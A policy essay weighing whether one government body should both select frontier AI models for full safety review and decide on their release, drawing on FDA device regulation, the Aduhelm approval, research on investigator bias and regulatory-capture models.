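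Medical devices are a better comparison for frontier AI than drugs are. Every drug with a new active ingredient needs a full review, so nobody has to pick out the risky ones. Devices range from bandages to heart valves, and only about one device application in fifty goes through the FDA's most demanding review. The agency both decides how to sort devices and rules on them.

### Three classes and the routes to market

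The FDA has sorted devices into about 1,700 types and put each type in one of three classes, according to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class I carries the lowest risk, and makers can sell about three-quarters of the types in it without first notifying the agency. Class II devices carry more risk and usually must meet extra requirements, such as a performance standard. Class III contains the riskiest devices, including many that keep patients alive. The class depends partly on what the maker says the device is for, so a scalpel for cutting tissue in general may face different rules from one for cutting the cornea.

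Most devices that need the FDA's permission take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Makers can often show this without a clinical trial.

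A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in Class III, even if it is harmless. Its maker can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to move it to Class I or II. If the agency agrees, the device can go on sale and serve as a predicate for later ones.

Other Class III devices generally need full premarket approval. The maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials.

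The applications in the table come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, and the count of authorisations comes from Fitzgerald (2026), *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities*.

| Route | Applications, year to September 2025 | Authorisations, calendar year 2025 | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 4,151 (96%) | 3,238 | 90 days |
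| De Novo | 69 (2%) | 27 | 150 days |
| Full premarket approval | 90 (2%) | 41 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee |

The two columns cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a success rate. The 90 full applications also include major changes to devices that already had approval. Neither column includes the exempt devices, and counting them would make the share that gets a full review even smaller.

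The targets leave out the days when the FDA is waiting for the maker to answer questions. With those days included, 510(k) applications from the year to September 2024 took an average of 139 days, and full applications from the year before took an average of 302 days.

For most devices, sorting largely settles how much evidence the maker must produce. Much of the sorting happens before any particular product arrives, because the FDA classifies types of device rather than individual companies' products. Officials therefore have less room for prejudgment than they would if they screened case by case. They use more judgment when they decide whether a device is equivalent to its predicate. If they decide it isn't, the device falls into Class III and its maker has to try a harder route, either De Novo or full approval.

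A similar route for AI would spare developers a full review of every minor update, but small differences can add up. Suppose a regulator cleared any model that was no more than 10% better than its predecessor at some dangerous task. After ten such steps, the newest model could be about 2.6 times as good as the original, with no full review of any of the ten. Romney's 2024 bill avoided this problem by comparing each model with what a person could do without any covered model.

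### Surgical mesh

The FDA's handling of transvaginal mesh shows what can happen when a risky product gets the lighter review. Surgeons used the mesh to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or another organ drops and presses on the vagina. They could also repair the prolapse with the patient's own tissue. The FDA had put surgical mesh in Class II, and from 2002 it cleared products for this operation through the 510(k) route because they were similar to older meshes.

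According to the FDA's account of the case, the agency warned of serious complications in October 2008. In some patients the mesh wore through the vaginal wall. After an outside panel met in September 2011, the FDA considered moving this use of mesh to Class III. In 2012 it ordered manufacturers to study their products. FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014) formally proposed the move, which the agency completed in January 2016. Manufacturers then had until July 2018 to apply for full approval.

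Thousands of patients had sued by April 2019, Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh*. That month, more than ten years after the first warning, the FDA refused to approve the last three products and ordered Boston Scientific and Coloplast to stop selling them. Public Citizen complains in *Banning sales of surgical mesh* that women were still being injured while the manufacturers prepared their applications.

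In 2021 and 2022, the FDA reported that the final studies had found the two companies' meshes about as safe and effective after three years as surgery without mesh. It still considered the risks too high for the benefits, because only mesh can wear through tissue. Its advisers had said in 2019 that mesh should work better than surgery without it to justify that risk. The studies covered only a few products, so they don't show that earlier ones were safe. The full route required more than matching ordinary surgery, whereas a 510(k) applicant only has to match an existing device.

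Holding both roles might have made the FDA slow to admit that it had put mesh in the wrong class. But the published timeline also shows delays for new studies, a formal proposal and a long grace period, all of which a separate screening body might have needed too. For AI, the greater worry is that the FDA learned of its mistake from injured patients. A regulator that cleared an open model by mistake could not take it off the market in the same way.

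### Checks on the agency

The main check on the FDA's sorting is that the rules are public. Anyone can look up a mercury thermometer and see that it is in Class II. To move a type of device to another class, the agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments, so an official who dislikes a company can't quietly move its product to a harder route. The FDA says it must also publish a yearly list of the devices it has reclassified. Devices move both up and down, and in 2025 the agency moved some hepatitis B tests from Class III down to Class II.

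A device maker that can't tell how its product should be classified can pay a fee and ask the FDA for its view, in what the agency calls a 513(g) request. The June 2026 executive order likewise lets an AI developer ask whether a model is covered, but only the device maker can check the answer against published rules.

The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts on difficult applications, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. It rarely consults one about devices. Its performance report lists 67 full applications from the year ending September 2024, of which three went to a committee. None of the following year's applications had gone to one by September 2025.

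A device maker can appeal an unfavorable decision to the reviewer's supervisors. Since 2012 the law has required the FDA to record its scientific reasons for significant decisions, along with any serious disagreements among its staff, and has set deadlines for these appeals. A supervisor who did not write the decision may see its faults more easily, but still belongs to the same agency.

The last step is review by a court, where judges usually defer to the FDA's scientific judgment. Since 2024, however, they no longer have to accept the agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, therefore advises Congress to give any AI regulator explicit authority to interpret its own statute.

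Court review can also make a screening mistake harder to correct. In 2008 the FDA cleared a knee implant called Menaflex, and its own later review found that members of Congress had pressed it heavily to do so. The agency then decided that the implant was not equivalent to the earlier devices it had been compared with, and withdrew the clearance. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA should have used the formal procedure for reclassifying a device. The ruling protects makers from sudden reversals, but an AI regulator that had to follow such a procedure might need months to withdraw a mistaken clearance.

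Fees from applicants may also influence the agency. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that they pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the terms with industry every five years and promises to meet speed targets in return. For devices, the law allows it to collect extra fees if it meets some of those targets. Reviews would probably take longer without the fees, but depending on them gives the agency a reason to keep applicants satisfied.

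### Aduhelm and the working group

Officials who both refer a product for review and rule on it may lean towards approving it, not just towards refusing it, which has been the main worry so far. The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in June 2021 shows this danger. Reviewers had worked so closely with the applicant, Biogen, that they had in effect helped to build the company's case.

Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019, after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. At a conference two months later, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. In June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

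Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees spent 18 months investigating what followed. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), their report, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and the company in the year from July 2019. Nobody knows the full number, because the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts.

In November 2020 the agency asked an advisory committee about the drug. FDA staff and Biogen wrote the briefing document together, which let Biogen see the agency's views in advance. The FDA had previously written joint briefing documents only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move a paragraph the staff had drafted to the company's own section. The agency's statisticians had serious doubts about the data, but the investigators found that the document did not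 adequately represent those doubts.

None of the committee's 11 members recommended approval. In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also took an unfavourable view. The agency then switched to a different legal standard, called accelerated approval, which required only that the drug remove a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this removal be reasonably likely to help patients. It had considered the drug under the ordinary standard for nine months and spent about three weeks on the new one. It never asked the advisory committee about the change. Dunn signed the approval letter, though more senior officials also took part in the decision.

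The FDA's own review, completed a week before the approval, was milder than Congress's. It found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen's application were inappropriate, and noted that the agency often gives extra help with diseases that lack good treatments. But it found that the collaboration had exceeded the norm in some respects, that managers had dealt with the scientific dispute too late, and that the joint document had been a mistake while FDA offices disagreed. It recommended keeping better records and producing joint documents only when the agency has a single view.

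The congressional investigators made similar recommendations in December 2022. The FDA replied that it had already begun making such changes, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. The agency also defended accelerated approval and said it would keep using it where appropriate, Fortune (2022) reported. Biogen stood by its conduct and quoted the FDA's review in its defence.

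The theory behind the approval was plausible. In 2022 a trial of lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, found that it slowed patients' decline, but this came too late to justify the decision on Aduhelm. Most of the agency's checks had worked, since the statisticians, the outside advisers and the internal council all raised doubts. But none of them could stop the approval, and the officials in charge could change the standard after the evidence had failed to meet the original one.

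AI reviewers will probably need just as much contact with developers, who know their models best. The kind of help that OpenAI and Anthropic offered government testers in 2026 can make a review faster and better informed, but it can also turn reviewers into partners in the release. Separating screening from the release decision would not prevent this if the people who worked with the developer still wrote the final assessment.

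### Would the system work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models in this way may not exist yet, though they could develop. They see two main obstacles. The first is enforcing the tests and the limits on development and release. The second, probably more important, is that AI testers have no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Researchers running a drug trial can count how many of several thousand patients suffered liver damage, but a model might cause one catastrophe or none.

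Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. The FDA gets help from doctors, who control prescriptions, and insurers, who may refuse to pay for an unapproved product. AI has few such gatekeepers, although companies that rent out computing power could report very large training runs.

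The FDA has authorised more than 1,300 AI medical devices, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, and its rules for them partly address the problem of products that keep changing after approval. A maker can submit a plan that lists future changes and explains how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, those changes need no new application. This approach works better for software that reads X-rays than for a frontier model, whose developer may not know what abilities the next round of training will add.

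Carpenter and Ezell therefore favour learning by experiment. The FDA itself started with less power. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market but not stop them from entering it, and review before sale came only in the 1930s. Lighter rules for AI, such as a duty to report test results, could similarly teach officials what to measure before Congress gives them a veto. The two researchers acknowledge that officials might learn their first serious lesson from an irreversible disaster.

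Other critics reject approval altogether. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, the policy analyst Daniel Castro argues that models are closer to software or speech than to drugs, and that American law has long rejected requiring official permission to publish. He also expects a government veto to make technical decisions political. Events in June 2026, a few weeks after he wrote, partly supported this prediction, although there was no approval law.

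Castro's point about speed is stronger. He notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop a model in months. The gap is smaller for medical devices because most of them avoid the full review. But even the 139-day average for a 510(k) would be a long wait for a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind.

Castro also argues that requiring approval would add little safety, because foreign developers would keep releasing models that anyone can download. If those models are as capable as the American ones, blocking an American model achieves little. If they are some months behind, holding back an American model could give software companies time to fix the flaws that model can find. Castro himself wants better cybersecurity, which takes time. Carpenter and Ezell add that foreign rules don't always stay weaker, since European drug regulators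 gradually moved towards the stricter American standard.

Castro would give CAISI more money to test models with their developers, instead of requiring approval. This would ease the shortage of expert reviewers without delaying any release. But it would fill only one of the two gaps Rasser identified, because CAISI still could not act on a bad result.

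## Arguments for and against combining the two roles

The shortage of people who can test frontier models is the most practical argument for letting one body both choose models for full review and rule on their release.

### Scarce experts

The argument assumes that both jobs need people who understand the tests, and that a second body would take some of them from the first. There are few such people to divide. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the full cost of one technical expert at CAISI at about $350,000 a year. With IFP's allowances for overheads, contractors and computing power, CAISI's $15 million would support about 33 people. Two bodies of equal size would have 16 or 17 each, including managers.

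IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. A House bill would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects CAISI to need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Staffing is also a limit, since CAISI hires only US citizens, according to NIST, its parent agency. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models. It is unclear how many were as thorough as a full review would have to be.

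The second assumption is weak because a separate body that rules on release doesn't need its own laboratory. The judge in Anthropic's draft bill would run no tests, and a panel of four experts would cost about $1.8 million a year at IFP's rates. But like any outside panel, it would depend on the people who ran the tests, so this cheap form of separation is only partial. With a budget of $15 million a year, the United States may not be able to afford more than that. With $84 million, Congress could pay for a second team.

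### Handovers and speed

A tester learns more about a model than the final report contains. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. If a separate body rules on release, it may never receive some of that knowledge. In October 2026 a White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This is some evidence that working across organisations is hard, though an official who wanted more control over an agency would have a motive to give that reason.

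Unwritten knowledge can also make a ruling unfair. *Greenlighting Administrative Prosecution* (Asimow, 2023) examines American agencies whose leaders both approve charges and decide cases, drawing on interviews with former officials of the FTC, the SEC and other agencies. Asimow warns that leaders may rely on opinions and anecdotes that staff shared with them in private before the hearing, which the accused company can't answer because it never hears them. Opponents of a dual role therefore want to exclude some of the knowledge that its supporters want to keep. If testers can write that knowledge down, a second body can read it and the developer can reply, but a ruling based on knowledge they can't write down will be very hard to challenge.

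Splitting the roles between two bodies takes time, because the first has to write up the case and the second has to read it. If a review lasts 30 days and the new panel needs ten days to learn the case, it spends a third of the review doing so.

Combining the roles can also cause delays. Asimow's interviewees said that SEC commissioners received perhaps five to ten memos a week asking them to approve action against a company, each 50 to 75 pages long. The interviewees estimated that enforcement took up 40% or more of the commissioners' time. A single official who decided every AI referral and every ruling could easily delay both.

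Slater, Thomas and Waelbroeck (2008), in *Competition law proceedings before the European Commission*, argue that companies accept decisions more readily from an independent court and appeal less often. If so, cases might be settled sooner even though the court takes longer to reach its first decision. This benefit is smaller in AI, where a developer may prefer releasing its next model to appealing a decision about the last one.

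### One standard and one body to blame

If one body does both jobs, its leaders can apply the same priorities to choosing models and ruling on them. With separate bodies, a developer would waste months if the screener cared mainly about hacking and the body that ruled cared mainly about biological weapons. Asimow considers this consistency a strong reason for agency heads to approve charges themselves, because choosing cases is a way of making policy. All eight of his SEC interviewees believed that staff would have been more aggressive without the need for the commissioners' approval. Leaders can also overrule staff who are too cautious. At the FTC, the commissioners voted three to two to sue to stop Meta from buying the company Within, although their staff had advised against it.

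Choosing models for review and ruling on their release should be based on the same list of dangers, but the two decisions don't need the same standard of proof. Congress could set that list in a statute, which could bind two bodies as easily as one. If one body makes both decisions, its leaders may also make the same mistake in each.

Supporters of a single body add that it couldn't shift blame to another. If the roles were divided and a dangerous model reached the public without a full review, the body that chooses models for review could say that the other would have approved it anyway, and the body that rules on release could say that it never saw the model. If one office did both jobs, Congress would know whom to question.

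But Congress can only question decisions it knows about. Brook and Cseres (2024), in *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement*, describe choosing cases as an essential part of regulators' work that is largely invisible from outside. American courts generally refuse to review an agency's decision to bring or drop a case. ABC News reported that CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress were asking why in August. A separate body that ruled on release would see every model referred to it and could complain about weak referrals. It would not see the models that the screener had let through without a full review, so it would add little accountability for wrongly skipped reviews, which are the more dangerous kind of mistake.

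### Wils on the bias of investigators

Wouter Wils, a competition lawyer who has worked for the European Commission, analysed prejudgment in *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function* (2004). He compared the accuracy and cost of decisions under the Commission's system with those under a system in which it would have to bring its cases to a court. He identified three sources of bias, which Slater and colleagues summarise.

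One argument against combining the two roles is the risk of confirmation bias, which leads investigators to favour evidence for what they already believe and to accept an argument more readily if they like its conclusion. The Commission normally opens a case only when its officials expect to find a breach, so they start with a belief to confirm. An official with discretion over which AI models get a full safety review would start with one too.

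Wils also points to officials' wish to justify their past work. An official who has pushed a case forward is reluctant to conclude that it was weaker than it looked, and may have to explain the wasted effort to superiors or the public. This applies even when a threshold triggered the referral, once the review has taken months of scarce experts' time.

Finally, agencies like to show that they are active. The Commission publishes statistics on its fines, and commissioners have boasted of them in speeches, so officials may pursue doubtful cases to keep the numbers up. An AI regulator that reported each year how many models it had blocked would be tempted to block models on doubtful grounds. One that promised quick reviews, as the FDA does in return for fees, would be tempted to approve too many.

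Separating the roles reduces some of these sources of bias more than others. New decision-makers have no past work to justify, but they may still pick up the investigators' beliefs from the file. A separate agency can also want impressive statistics as much as a combined one, although a court does not, because nobody judges it by how many companies it punishes.

Slater and colleagues go further and call the effect of the bias on decisions "definite but immeasurable", though it is hard to be certain of an effect that nobody can measure. Two of the three also worked for a law firm, Ashurst. Slater and colleagues found that the investigating authority could itself impose penalties for breaking competition law in 14 of the then 27 EU countries, while the other 13 gave the decision to an independent body or court. So experience hadn't led European legislators to one answer. Wils, in *The Compatibility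 with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, later concluded that human rights law gives no reason to abandon the Commission's system. That conclusion is about whether the dual role is legal in Europe and doesn't show whether it produces accurate decisions.

Asimow accepts that the danger exists but thinks it is smaller than critics claim. He gives four reasons: a ruling requires a higher standard of proof, agency leadership turns over, leaders know that the first presentation of a case is one-sided, and most cases settle before leaders have to rule. He cites two comparisons of FTC rulings, one by Ohlhausen and one by Nicole Durkin, which support opposite conclusions.

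Much of this reassurance depends on a long gap between the two decisions. Asimow's interviewees could barely remember approving some of the charges they later judged. If a referral and a ruling are 30 days apart, the same official will still be in office and will remember the referral.

### What experiments have found

A 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw isolated the effect of having made the first decision. He asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others learned that a different executive had already chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done well or badly and asked them to divide another $20 million. After bad news, students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

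The money was imaginary and the students were not regulators, but an AI official could behave in much the same way. If a review found nothing wrong, the official who had asked for it might order more tests instead of closing it.

Professionals may judge cases more evenly than students, at least until they decide to prosecute. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, had Swedish prosecutors assess criminal cases before, during and after that decision. The prosecutors were reasonably balanced until they pressed charges, then leaned towards guilt. In a second experiment, 60 law and psychology students leaned towards the guilt of arrested suspects throughout. Experience may explain the difference, though students and prosecutors differ in other ways.

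If prosecutors can stay balanced while they only suspect someone, referring a model for full review on a low standard may do little to bias the body's later ruling, while a formal finding that the model is dangerous may bias it much more. The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act would then be riskier than ordinary screening. But prosecutors who have pressed charges are supposed to argue for them, so any loss of balance at that point may reflect their new role as much as a new belief.

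Other experiments suggest that changing the decision-maker is not always enough, because what the new one already knows may matter just as much. *Justice at Risk*, a 2025 paper on criminal evidence, describes studies in which students and police officers who initially believed a suspect was guilty judged an alibi differently, which then affected how they saw the next piece of evidence. In another study, people who knew of incriminating DNA evidence rated a later eyewitness identification as stronger. Researchers call this a bias snowball. An alarming benchmark score could similarly make an ambiguous test result look worse, even to a new official, if that official reads the score first.

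### When the bias favours release

David Schoorman's 1988 study of performance ratings for 354 clerical workers in a public organisation found that early decisions can bias people's later judgments in either direction. Compared with supervisors who had taken no part in the hiring decision, those who had supported hiring a worker gave higher ratings, and those who had opposed it but been overruled gave lower ones.

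An official who cleared one version of an AI model without a full review could likewise be reluctant to call the next version dangerous, because unless the model had clearly changed, that would mean admitting a mistake. One former SEC official similarly told Asimow that commissioners who voted against bringing a case may be reluctant to find the company guilty later, because that would suggest they had voted wrongly.

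The workload also gives a combined body a reason to refer fewer models for full review. If each review took four people two months (an invented figure), the 27 reviews in the example of 100 models would take 18 person-years, more than half of what 33 people can do in a year. Each referral the body avoided would save it eight person-months. If it referred seven of the ten dangerous models instead of nine, three would reach the public even if it ruled correctly on every model it reviewed.

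A separate screener would get the blame for missing a dangerous model but wouldn't do the reviews itself, so it would probably refer too many models. That is safer than referring too few, as long as the reviewers can handle the load. If they can't, they will rush and may clear dangerous models.

A body that leaned towards refusal might at least offset its own reluctance to refer models. In the theory set out in Padilla's *The Psychology of Competition Agencies* (2025), competition authorities overestimate how likely companies are to have broken the law and discount evidence to the contrary, because conflicting evidence is uncomfortable. Padilla concludes that this pessimism may nevertheless benefit consumers and the economy. Similar pessimism might be beneficial in AI regulation if blocking a safe model did much less harm than releasing a dangerous one. But a legislature that wanted more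 caution could put the burden of proof on developers, which could be debated openly, unlike officials' private pessimism.

### Concessions without a ruling

Asimow writes that the decision to bring charges is often the most important moment for a company under investigation, because most cases end in a settlement. Some prosecutors bring more charges than they need in order to force one. Companies may also avoid challenging an agency in court because they will have to deal with it again.

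An AI developer would be under even more pressure, since a review could use up much of the time before a rival releases a better model. An official could offer not to refer a model for full review in return for better safeguards, which might benefit everyone. But the official could also ask for early access, computing power or silence about a policy dispute, and the terms would not appear in any ruling.

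An official who chooses which models get a full review can ask a developer for concessions in exchange for not ordering one. Separating the roles doesn't remove this power, as the CMA's first-phase settlements show, because a full review is equally burdensome for the developer whoever rules afterwards. But with separate roles, a developer that refuses can make its case to someone who didn't ask for the concession. If the same official will also rule, the developer may worry that refusing will hurt its case.

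### Capture by industry or politicians

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, supports mandatory vetting but shares the Center for American Progress's worry that a president could misuse power over releases. Cooper and Kovacic explain why politics can influence a regulator even without an order. Regulators rely on flawed rules of thumb and think about the short term, which leads them towards policies their political overseers prefer. They may also expect rewards for choosing those policies.

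Dividing the roles is a traditional way to stop companies from buying a regulator's silence, and the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modelled it formally in 1999. In their model, a legislature wants to regulate a company but can't observe everything relevant about it. Regulators may discover facts that the company wants to hide, and the company can offer them favours to keep quiet. A single regulator that discovers two such facts can sell its silence on both. If two regulators each look for one fact, neither knows what the other has found. Each has less to sell and is less sure what its silence is worth to the company, so the legislature can keep both honest at a lower cost.

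The result assumes that the legislature is honest and can reward regulators for telling the truth. It also assumes that the regulators look for different facts, don't make a joint deal with the company, and can hide evidence but not invent it.

Several of these points look doubtful for AI. A screener and a full reviewer would often look for the same dangerous capability. The president could also coordinate two bodies whose heads he can dismiss. The division of responsibility between offices is already unclear. According to CNA, Lutnick invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI jointly with him in spring 2026.

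The theoretical model also doesn't address a problem created by the order of the steps. When the roles are separate, a developer can get a dangerous AI model released if either the screener doesn't refer it or the second body approves it, while a politician who wants to block a safe one unfairly needs the help of both bodies. If each body independently had a 10% chance of being open to improper influence, the chance that at least one was open to it would be 19% and the chance that both were would be 1%, compared with 10% for a single combined body.

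| Improper result (invented figures) | One body | Two independent bodies |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model gets through | 10% | 19% |
| A safe model is blocked | 10% | 1% |

On these figures, dividing the roles protects developers very well but leaves the public less protected than before. People who mainly fear a vindictive president should therefore want two bodies, but people who mainly fear a powerful industry should hesitate. An automatic threshold would reduce the danger that the second group fears, because developers couldn't sway it with favours.

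### Opposed advocates

Another well-known model from 1999, by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, concerns how hard people look for evidence. Someone must choose one of two opposed options or a compromise. Evidence may exist for either option, but investigators have to put in effort to find it, and nobody can observe that effort. Their rewards can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose one investigator has to look for evidence for both sides. If the investigator finds some for each, it cancels out and the result is a compromise, just as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator rewarded for a clear result would therefore stop after finding evidence for one side, since evidence for the other would cancel out the first, and one rewarded for a compromise wouldn't need to look at all. But two investigators who each want their own side to win both have a reason to keep searching.

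The options in an AI review might be to refuse release or allow it without limits, with conditional release as the compromise. The developer will argue for release, but nobody has an equally strong reason to look for evidence against it unless the law gives someone that job. The official who referred the model for review would be a natural choice. That official's leaning towards refusal would be a defect in a judge, but it would help in arguing against release if someone else made the ruling.

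The theoretical model therefore supports having one person refer an AI model for full review and another rule on its release, but both could work for the same agency. It assumes that evidence is hard to fake, and the argument works best if neither side can easily hide what it finds. A developer controls most of the information about its AI model, and the two sides would be as unequal here as in court, so a contest between them might produce a lot of evidence for release and little against it.

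### The same tests twice

A body with both roles may use the same tests at both steps and so repeat its mistakes. In the example of 100 models, the screener wrongly refers 18 of the 90 safe ones, or 20%. If the full review only repeated the screener's test, it would flag all 18 again. A different test with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would flag only three or four. If the first test had missed a dangerous skill in a referred model, repeating it would miss the skill again.

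IFP notes that a set of tests can last for many years before it needs a major update, so a small agency will want to save money by reusing the same tests. A different team may also find different problems. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in their documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Those documents credited none to CAISI, though it may have reported others privately. The comparison still suggests that a second set of testers is worth having.

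This argument supports using different tests, but it only indirectly supports having different bodies, because one agency can run two sets of tests and separate agencies can still use the same benchmark.

### The example with two kinds of mistake

Changing the numbers in the example shows the risk of each arrangement. If one body does both jobs, prejudgment could lead it to block six safe models instead of two. Two bodies might divide the work fairly, but a poor handover could lead the second to block only six dangerous models instead of eight.

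| Out of 100 models (invented figures) | Original | One body, with prejudgment | Two bodies, with a poor handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Dangerous models released | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Safe models blocked | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Safe models released | 88 | 84 | 88 |

For every 100 models submitted, one body would block four more safe models because of prejudgment, while two bodies would release two more dangerous ones because of the poor handover. On these figures, one body is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than twice as much harm as blocking a safe one. If better records meant that the handover let through only one more dangerous model in every 200 submitted, one body would be better only if releasing a dangerous model did more than eight times as much harm. If the handover lost no information, two bodies would be better whatever the ratio of the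 harms.

For the disasters that most of the American bills have in mind, the ratio is probably far above eight. Prejudgment against developers, the usual objection to a dual role, would then matter less than any difference in how many dangerous models get through. But if a single body also referred too few models for full review, to save itself work, and so blocked only six dangerous ones, it would do no better than the divided system on dangerous models and worse on safe ones. The choice would then depend mainly on whether more dangerous models get through because of the handover between two bodies or because a single body refers too few.

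### What would have to be measured

A government would have far too few models to measure prejudgment by randomly assigning each referred model to either the official who referred it or a new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from two in 18 to six in 18, by the usual statistical standard, the government would need about 54 safe models in each group. In the example, 100 submissions produce 18 safe referrals, so this would take 600 submissions, far more than Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028. Officials also wouldn't know which of the blocked models had been safe.

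Simulated cases would be quicker. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin gave 60 Swedish police officers 12 scenarios. The officers either decided whether to apprehend a suspect or learned what another officer or a prosecutor had decided, and then prepared questions for an interrogation. Reviewers of AI models could work through old or invented model files in the same way, sometimes after making the referral themselves and sometimes after someone else had made it. Busy professionals do take part in such research, as 105 Dutch judges did for *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding* (2020).

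Researchers could measure what is lost in a handover by training some models to have a hidden dangerous skill. One team would decide whether each model needs a full review and rule on its release, while a second team would rule using only the first team's file. Because the researchers would know which models were dangerous, they could count how many each team missed, record how many days the handover added, and see whether a fuller file helped.

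Mistakes at the screening step are the hardest to count. Fully reviewing a random sample of the models that the screener cleared could catch some, but if only one of the 73 cleared models is dangerous, a sample of ten has a 14% chance of including it. Planting known dangerous models among the submissions, without telling the screener, would also help. So would comparing referral rates in busy and quiet months, since a body that refers fewer models when its reviewers are busy is probably saving itself work.

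Even with all these results, legislators would have to decide how many safe models they were willing to block to stop one dangerous one. Their answer could differ for closed and open models.

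## Safeguards for a body that holds both roles

A legislature that gives one body both roles can still limit the damage with safeguards at each step. Most of these require few resources compared with a full review. The rest require a second set of experts, and a shortage of experts is often why the legislature chose a single body.

### At screening

A published threshold lets a developer work out early whether the government will want to review its model, and lets outsiders notice if officials spare a favoured company. PYMNTS reported that a former Biden administration adviser called the American process of June 2026, which had no such threshold, an "almost vibes-based system". However, developers can aim just below a known threshold, and any threshold goes out of date. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill under which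 the Energy secretary could propose a new definition of a covered model, but only Congress could bring it into force. That protects developers from sudden changes, but an outdated definition could stay in force for years. The European rule, which lets the Commission move the threshold unless legislators object, suits AI better. De Mooy would publish the capability level that triggers a review, for instance in automated hacking, and keep only the tests secret.

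Written reasons for a referral make it harder for officials to change their objection halfway through, as the Commission did in the Schneider merger. Written reasons for not referring a model are more important, because nobody looks at a cleared model again. In Britain in 2003, a software company, IBA Health, persuaded the Competition Appeal Tribunal to overturn a decision not to refer a merger between two of its rivals. It would have struggled to do so without knowing the grounds for the decision. Writing reasons for the 73 models cleared in the invented example would take about 37 working days, at half a day each, compared with 18 person-years for the 27 full reviews. De Mooy asks for written reasons at the end of a review, but the American bills seem to require none when officials decide not to start one.

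A developer also needs a quick way to dispute whether its model is covered. Existing procedures are too slow to copy. The FDA has 60 days to answer a company that asks how it would classify a device, and the European Commission has no deadline for answering a developer that contests its classification. An AI regulator could have someone outside the screening team decide the dispute within five working days, and start testing in the meantime so that a developer can't gain time by filing a hopeless objection. De Mooy's proposed appeal to another government authority could cover such disputes, but it would probably take longer than five days.

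To catch models that wrongly skipped full review, someone other than the screener could pick a few cleared models at random and send them to full review. The US tax authority similarly audits randomly chosen returns to learn what its usual selection misses. Reviewing seven of the 73 cleared models would add about a quarter to the reviewers' work. Seven clean results would still be weak evidence that the screener was doing well, because even if a fifth of the cleared models were dangerous, about one in five samples of that size would contain none of them.

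A better sample would favour close calls. Officials could rank the cleared models by how close they came to a referral. If only one of the 73 was dangerous and it ranked in the top 20, drawing all seven from those 20 would catch it 35% of the time, compared with 10% for a purely random draw. A few draws should still come from the rest, or a screener could hide a model by ranking it low. Sampling would probably help most by deterring officials from clearing models as a favour or to save work, since they would know that someone else might review the decision. Reviewers could examine sampled closed models after release to spare developers a delay, but they would have to examine open models before release.

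None of the American bills appears to require such a sample. The closest proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would have the government permanently carry out a share of all examinations, even if private evaluators took over most of them. That would test the evaluators' work but would not find models that nobody had chosen to examine.

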